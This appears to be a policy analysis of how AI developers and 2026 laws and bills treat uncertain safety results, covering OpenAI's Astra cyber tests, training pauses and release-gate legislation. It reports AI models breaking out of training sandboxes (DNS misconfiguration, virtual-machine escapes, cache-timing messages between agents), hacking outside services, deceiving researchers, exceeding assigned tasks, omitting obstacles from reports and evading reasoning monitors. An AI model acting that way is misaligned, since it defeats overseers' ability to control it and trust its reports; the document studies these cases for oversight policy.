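OpenAI had not finished its safeguards for a Critical model when it got an unclear result on Astra on 6 August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company told the White House it would delay the release, and quotes an official as saying that it did so voluntarily. Internally, OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new controls.

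More testing soon settled what Astra could do. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra also did well on that test, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In a separate test led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended web browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

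The remaining question was whether the safeguards were good enough for release. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker could still succeed. If ten different jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, at least one would do so about 59% of the time. OpenAI also relies on filters and monitoring to catch what the model fails to refuse.

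OpenAI tested Astra's behaviour with traps modelled on the Hugging Face attack. It gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. By the 3/n rule, 100 such tests without an attempt would still be consistent with a true rate as high as about 3%. The result also means less if Astra recognised the traps, and METR had warned about clean results of this kind. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, describes GPT-6 Astra as already "highly evaluation aware", sometimes without the model saying so.

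OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It planned to give the most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, and then to more people who defend computer systems. It warned other users that the new monitoring would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. In effect, OpenAI replaced a long halt for all users with brief halts on particular tasks, some of them mistaken.

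OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, before announcing on 1 September that Astra was Critical. By then it considered its safeguards sufficient, so its rules for Critical models never completely halted Astra's development.

### OpenAI's training pauses

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning that followed the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. Until then, OpenAI had mainly monitored the uses it thought riskiest and hadn't covered every run in which a model could use tools.

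OpenAI required stronger isolation and wider monitoring before it resumed the paused work. It designed its network controls so that one compromised program or service couldn't open a path to the internet by itself. OpenAI itself decided when there was enough evidence of alignment from smaller runs to restart the largest one. Neither of its announcements about the pause specifies a test result that would have kept that run on hold.

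The new protections failed in part about three weeks after the large run restarted. On 20 September, a model in training reached the live internet through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates web addresses. The new monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI had also replayed the July attack through the new monitoring, which produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

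OpenAI paused training again, for 11 days. To test its defences, it set teams of AI agents to break out of the training environment, and they succeeded in several ways, including escaping from virtual machines (simulated computers that isolate a program from the real one) and reaching the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that agents on separate tasks passed messages by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. One of the flaws the agents found was in Brotli, a compression tool widely used outside OpenAI.

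OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October. In a statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. It hadn't required proof that agents could never escape. This standard may be reasonable, since no computer system is perfectly secure. But OpenAI published it only on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, when it was too late for outsiders to object.

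On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety groups, reported flaws they had found in some of OpenAI's protections during a pilot review earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they hadn't verified the fixes.

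The September pause led OpenAI to train its most advanced models without access to the live internet, using a stored copy of web material instead. It will keep this restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't explained what those safeguards would be. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions to advance a model to the next stage, and that a board committee may oversee them, so the people who judge the evidence still work for OpenAI or sit on the board of its foundation.

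### Anthropic's pause and the shelved model

Anthropic also halted some of its work that summer. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. A month later, it said in a post that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The order of events suggests that the break-ins, more than any unclear test result, led to the pause. Anthropic introduced its 14-day waiting period for new models later.

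GPT-6.1 Astra is different because OpenAI shelved it over its behaviour in internal tests, where it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected to release it in October as a major improvement, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

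These results were clearly bad, so a default-proceed gate with a capable objector might also have stopped the model. They also emerged eight days after the internet breach, while training was still paused, which may have made OpenAI less willing to take a risk.

OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was its first released model rated High for AI self-improvement and was also rated Critical for cyber ability. According to OpenAI's report on the model, which thezvi quotes, it behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, it showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

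OpenAI strengthened its monitoring before the release. thezvi credits the company with reporting the problems plainly, but he thinks similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The release is rather vague about the standard that GPT-6.1 missed. OpenAI evidently considered these faults tolerable and the earlier model's intolerable, but it has not published a limit that outsiders could compare either model with.

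### How far the pattern holds

In these cases, companies usually added safeguards when a test result was unclear, and seldom halted completely. All four models in the table of releases fit this pattern, although Astra also had a partial pause and a delay. The exception is METR's measurement of Sol, which METR did not consider a reason to treat the model as Critical.

There may be many more results like Sol's, which is public because METR published it. Companies have good reason to announce safeguards they add as a precaution, but they have nothing to announce when they treat an unclear result as a pass. The four precautionary cases therefore show that companies can count uncertainty against a model, but not how often they do.

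The three training pauses, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, followed incidents. The halt of GPT-6.1 Astra did not, and neither did the partial pause on Astra in August, which followed an unclear test. The August cases are hard to separate because OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face attack and the Astra result as reasons for slowing down. The companies decided for themselves when to stop and restart, except for a suspension that the US government ordered in June.

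A halt after an incident reveals little about how a company treats uncertainty, because a break-in at another company's systems is clear evidence of danger. OpenAI had continued training by default until the break-in gave it a reason to stop. Both times, the people who then had to justify a restart did so within weeks. The isolation they relied on for the first restart failed within a month.

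## Who must act to stop a release under AI laws and bills

Company frameworks leave the developer to judge its own evidence, but a law can let someone else overrule the developer. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had laws on the most capable AI models. The US Congress had passed none, but a bill before it, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency. Anthropic had circulated its own draft, which would require the government to persuade a court first. Others wanted to keep the most capable models off the market until a regulator approved them.

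| Rule | Who must act to stop a release | Who bears the burden | To what standard | How long a halt lasts | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | These laws let nobody block a release, but the state can sue over breaches | The state, to prove a breach | Ordinary civil proof | No halt | Release |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The developer must assess and reduce risks; the Commission must justify stepping in | Action must be "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed limit | Release |
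| US voluntary review | The developer | Nobody | None | As long as the developer agrees | Release |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | The federal government | The company, once it needs permission | Broad official discretion | No fixed limit | Release before an order, a continued halt after it |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The Commerce Secretary | The Secretary | "Adequate evidence" of imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Release, and the end of any halt |
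| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department and a federal court | The Commerce Department | An imminent catastrophe that no alternative would prevent, according to critics | As the court orders | Release |
| Approval regulation (proposal) | Nobody | The developer | Whatever the regulator sets | Until approval | Halt |
| UK Commons committee's proposal | A new regulator | The developer must support its safety claims; the regulator must decide to step in | Risks that the developer can't control | Unspecified | Probably release |

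### State and European laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state about a serious incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

No state office has to read the report before the developer releases the model. A developer could announce that it can't rule out a danger and release the model the same day, provided its own framework allowed this. It could also change the framework first, since it has 30 days to publish and explain a major change. The law penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, but lets the developer decide whether a release halts or proceeds by default.

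New York's RAISE Act came closer to a legal limit on release. As legislators passed it in 2025, it would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That was still a default-proceed gate, because the state would have had to prove the risk. Later amendments dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Rep. Lori Trahan co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, and her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* of it groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws as closely related. The FRONTIER Act would override state requirements for public disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

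States can also sue under their general laws. Eight states are suing OpenAI, thezvi reports, and want a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. They also want the court to bar the company from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) until it can ensure that such models are aligned. If the states persuade the court, the burden would shift to OpenAI, which could resume only after meeting those conditions.

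Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test those models (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, according to the Lebanese news site Libnanews. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

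The European Commission doesn't approve models before release. It can require extra safeguards if its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. That standard is lower than proof of danger, but a test that merely failed to rule out a danger might not meet it.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has stricter wording. Companies that sign it promise to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, and to send the Commission a report by the time the model goes on sale. But the company still decides what is acceptable. As with most chemicals under REACH, the company must supply evidence but can start selling before the regulator finds that evidence convincing.

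### Voluntary review and the June suspension

An American executive order on federal review of new models relies on developers' cooperation. Officials can ask a developer to delay a release, for example if a review goes badly, but the developer decides whether to delay it.

A compulsory review can still let releases proceed by default. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework that would require an evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI couldn't block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the review would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. US drug law before 1962 had a similar deadline, but it allowed the FDA to refuse a drug.

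Staffing is a concern. The UK's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which gets around $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

The federal government can already halt a model by other means. In June 2026 it used an export-control order to suspend two Anthropic models, including Fable 5. Export-control law doesn't require the government to go to court first, and it exempts most such decisions from the judicial review that other agencies face. A company under an order needs official permission to continue, so the halt remains in place if the government does nothing.

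thezvi thinks the episode showed that the government can take a model down first and argue later. He also calls the way it did so "terrible", because the improvised order permanently damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. He would prefer a formal power that a company could quickly challenge in court.

### The FRONTIER Act's halt ends by default

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain acts such as cyberattacks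 carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

A suspension would go through these steps:

- **Provisional order:** the Secretary makes a preliminary determination and can halt the model at once. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too close.
- **Hearing:** the developer has 10 days to ask for one, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide.
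- **First expiry:** the provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
- **Final order:** the Secretary needs a written finding, and the order lapses after 90 days.
- **Renewal:** each further period of up to 90 days needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Default proceed therefore applies twice. The model goes on sale unless the Secretary acts, and a suspended model returns to sale unless the Secretary acts again. To keep a model halted for a year, the Secretary would have to issue the provisional order, a final order and three renewals, with a new written finding for the final order and each renewal.

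A missed deadline could be hard to fix. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in effect, and can't repeat a provisional order without materially different facts. Suppose the developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the decision comes 30 days later. The Secretary then has five days to issue the final order. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the developer can resume, even though nothing about the model has changed. By contrast, a drug trial on clinical hold can't restart until the FDA lifts the hold.

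One reason to make a halt expire is that a developer may fix its safeguards within weeks. Another is that a regulator with no deadline could leave the model suspended out of inertia. The bill already covers the first case, since the Secretary must rescind an order once the risk has passed or the developer has met the order's conditions. The developer can apply for rescission at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. Expiry therefore matters mostly when the two sides still disagree, or when nobody in the department has looked at the case again.

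At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define "adequate", and the Secretary may appoint the hearing officer, so the burden may be lighter in practice than it sounds. Courts can't review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional claims. A court can set aside the final order only on limited grounds, such as that it is arbitrary or unlawful.

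An unclear test result might be enough for a halt under this bill. The Secretary has to show a "foreseeable and material" risk of catastrophe, which is easier than showing that the model is dangerous. If a developer reported that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability, the Secretary could argue that releasing the model without safeguards creates such a risk. The developer could reply that a gap in its tests doesn't make a catastrophe imminent. The text allows both readings, so the outcome would depend heavily on the first few cases.

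The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could then decide whether to suspend the model. For ordinary releases, the verifier would assess whether the developer's safeguards make the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is close to the expected-cost rule behind the halt threshold, but the developer would decide whether to release the model.

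In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says it wants Congress and the public to seriously debate whether companies with a strong incentive to release risky systems should be the ones to weigh the costs and benefits. It also warns that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop.

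The bill offers little protection against a mistaken open-weight release. Publishing a model's weights can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new public report but no permission. The Secretary could then order the developer to suspend the model and fine it up to $10 million a day for disobeying. The order could also cover models that other people built from the released model, if they knew of the order and were working with the developer, but neither the order nor the fines would retrieve copies of the weights.

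### Anthropic's draft and the court's role

Before Anthropic's own draft appeared, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) argued that government should be able to "block or deter" models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm, while avoiding "heavy-handed" regulation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that this went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington. The proposal covered biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and AI that speeds up AI development, according to Quartz (2026).

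On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case there to suspend a model. No other agency or official could suspend one. The thresholds for deaths and damage resemble those in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, a list that omits the fourth danger from June.

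Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, made the most detailed criticism of the burden. In comments that thezvi quotes, he says the department would have to explain why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would not defer to the department's judgement. The court would also have to consider how a halt might harm the developer, but would not be instructed to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. If this reading is right, the draft has the same weakness that made the EPA lose most of its asbestos ban under the 1976 chemicals law.

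Calvin also thinks the draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws or court orders to suspend a model. Nate Soares believes it would make blocking a dangerous AI even harder than it is under existing law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called it a "pretty reasonable" bill that is better than the FRONTIER Act in some of its provisions on auditors' access to information, but weaker on emergency shutdowns and rulemaking. The bill would let outside evaluators certify themselves, so he expects them to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least demanding audits.

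Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court's role. He compared it to emergency powers over workplace safety and chemicals, where courts can act quickly, and argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He accepted that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also said the draft wouldn't replace export controls or other national security powers, which appears to conflict with Stanciuc's account that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

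thezvi replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while losing control of an AI system might be permanent. Even under workplace law, he pointed out, a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer has had notice. Such an order lasts at most five days, but it stops the danger while the two sides prepare their arguments. A similar provision would remove much of the difference between Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act.

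The importance of that difference depends on how quickly the court acts. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and does 1 unit of good a day if it is safe and 50 units of harm a day if it is dangerous. If the Secretary suspends it immediately under the FRONTIER Act and the hearing process takes the full 40 days, the expected loss is 0.9 × 40 = 36 units of benefit. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays in use while a court considers the petition. If that takes ten days, the expected harm is 0.1 × 10 × 50 = 50 units.

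If the court ruled within a week, the second figure would fall to 35 and the two routes would be about equally good. If the chance of danger were only 5%, the ten-day court case would be clearly better, at 25 units against 38. These sums depend on both processes reaching the right decision and on harm building up steadily. If a single day of use could cause an irreversible disaster, the case for suspending first is much stronger.

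Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law. Cimino said the company wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating whether a developer can shut its model down. He was also open to changing the risk thresholds, and said Anthropic was looking for ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. He offered only to continue discussing the burden of proof for blocking a model.

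On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing further. The government could block models it considered unsafe.

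The threshold requirement sounds like default halt, at least if someone other than the developer decides whether the thresholds have been met. The speed limit is a weaker halt. A powerful new model couldn't help develop its successors for 60 to 90 days, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait. If the agency did nothing, the restriction would presumably end, as a suspension does under the FRONTIER Act. But the initial wait would apply to every such model without anyone having to show it was dangerous.

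### Proposals that keep the gate shut

Approval regulation would put the burden on the developer from the start, and a project would wait if the regulator did nothing. In *Certified Safe* (2024), Cole Salvador proposes it for only the largest AI projects, with one approval before large-scale training and another before deployment. The regulator would decide based on experiments that show whether the model is safe, and would keep monitoring it after release.

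Salvador discusses practical difficulties, including companies that deploy without permission, unreliable experiments and the expense of reviewing models that turn out to be harmless. The training gate would also need different evidence from the deployment gate. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the regulator would have to judge the developer's containment plans and its experience with smaller models.

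Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants a similar system. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that he called for FDA-style approval of AI in October. According to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, he told a podcast that drug companies have to convince the FDA before they can sell a product, which costs around a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least that requirement. In an interview published on 3 November, he proposed an international authority. Companies would have to give it evidence comparing a model's expected benefits with its possible harms before release.

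An international body could reduce a developer's fear that rivals abroad will overtake it during a review. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, were among 400 scientists who called for an international regulator in October (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). But it would need governments to enforce its decisions, and developers in countries that stayed outside it could still release models.

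The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found ten gaps in Britain's protections. The gaps include a lack of safety evidence before release, a lack of power to restrict or halt deployment, and weak safeguards for irreversible releases. The UK's AI Security Institute can test models only if companies cooperate. It can't require access to a model before release or act when its assessment differs from the company's.

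The committee wants a separate regulator that could pause risky training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services, according to SCL. Developers of high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims, give independent evaluators proper access and go through a new assessment after a major change. But a power to "delay or prohibit" suggests that the regulator has to act to stop a release, so a model could go on sale before the regulator had read the developer's evidence. Parliament could prevent this by requiring the regulator to accept the assessment before release.

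The government's first public response, on 30 November, relied on cooperation and included no new power to stop a release. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international guardrails that would keep humans in control and let independent experts check how developers manage risks. He also offered companies the AI Security Institute's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

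A ban is stricter than any approval system, because no evidence can make a release legal. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed permanently outlawing AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that it would let authoritarian states build such systems first and that AI's benefits are too great to give up.

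### Political misuse of a power to halt

Much of the dispute over Anthropic's draft is about whether the government would use the power honestly. Bullock pointed out that an emergency shutdown is among the easiest powers for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes, so even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit it. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that Anthropic was terrified of an executive branch that could make it stop at any moment. A Commerce Secretary works for the president, and two of Anthropic's models had already been suspended in June.

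Even a short halt can do serious commercial damage, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei called his company's own six-week delay to training its next model "very substantial". A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last slightly longer, and for most of that time the company couldn't ask a court to lift it on ordinary legal grounds. An official might be able to extract a concession just by threatening to issue an order.

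The bill partly protects against this by requiring the Secretary to give reasons, notify Congress within three days, and publish final orders. Every order has an end date. No official, including the president, could use another power to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, but an official who gave a different reason, such as foreign access to the technology, might avoid this limit.

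Approval regulation changes how officials could misuse their power. To hurt a company under the FRONTIER Act, an official has to sign an order that the company can challenge, whereas under approval regulation he could leave its application unanswered. To help a favoured company under the FRONTIER Act, he can ignore a warning about its model, and there may be no decision for anyone to challenge. Under approval regulation, he would have to sign the approval and give reasons for it.

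An approval law can make deliberate delay harder without allowing release by default. Like the 1962 drug law, it could set a deadline for the regulator but still prohibit release if the regulator missed it. It could also require written reasons for every decision, including a decision not to act on a verifier's warning.

Less discretion would also help. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says that a well-run system based on risk assessments would be ideal, but warns that subjective assessments leave it vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. Limits on something measurable, such as computing power, are harder to manipulate but cruder, since they treat careful and careless developers alike.

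Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects to any such regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei's essay has a lot about making AI behave well and nothing about keeping the regulators honest. He also expects large developers to end up writing the rules to keep out competitors. The British committee's proposal partly addresses his first worry by dividing the work. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. This makes it harder for one official to control the whole process, but it also lets each body wait for the others.

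A default-proceed law has its own political risk, because it offers little protection if the only person who can object doesn't want to. President Trump, who rejects AI regulation, wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A government with that view might never suspend a model under the FRONTIER Act, however good the evidence.

### What Congress could still pass

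American legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will have a majority in both houses of the new Congress. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democrats among the 100 senators and at least 250 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which he thinks an AI bill could probably get. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 House members, so the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects mandatory incident reports, whistleblower protection and "kill switches" to win broad support more easily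 than a strong standalone law.
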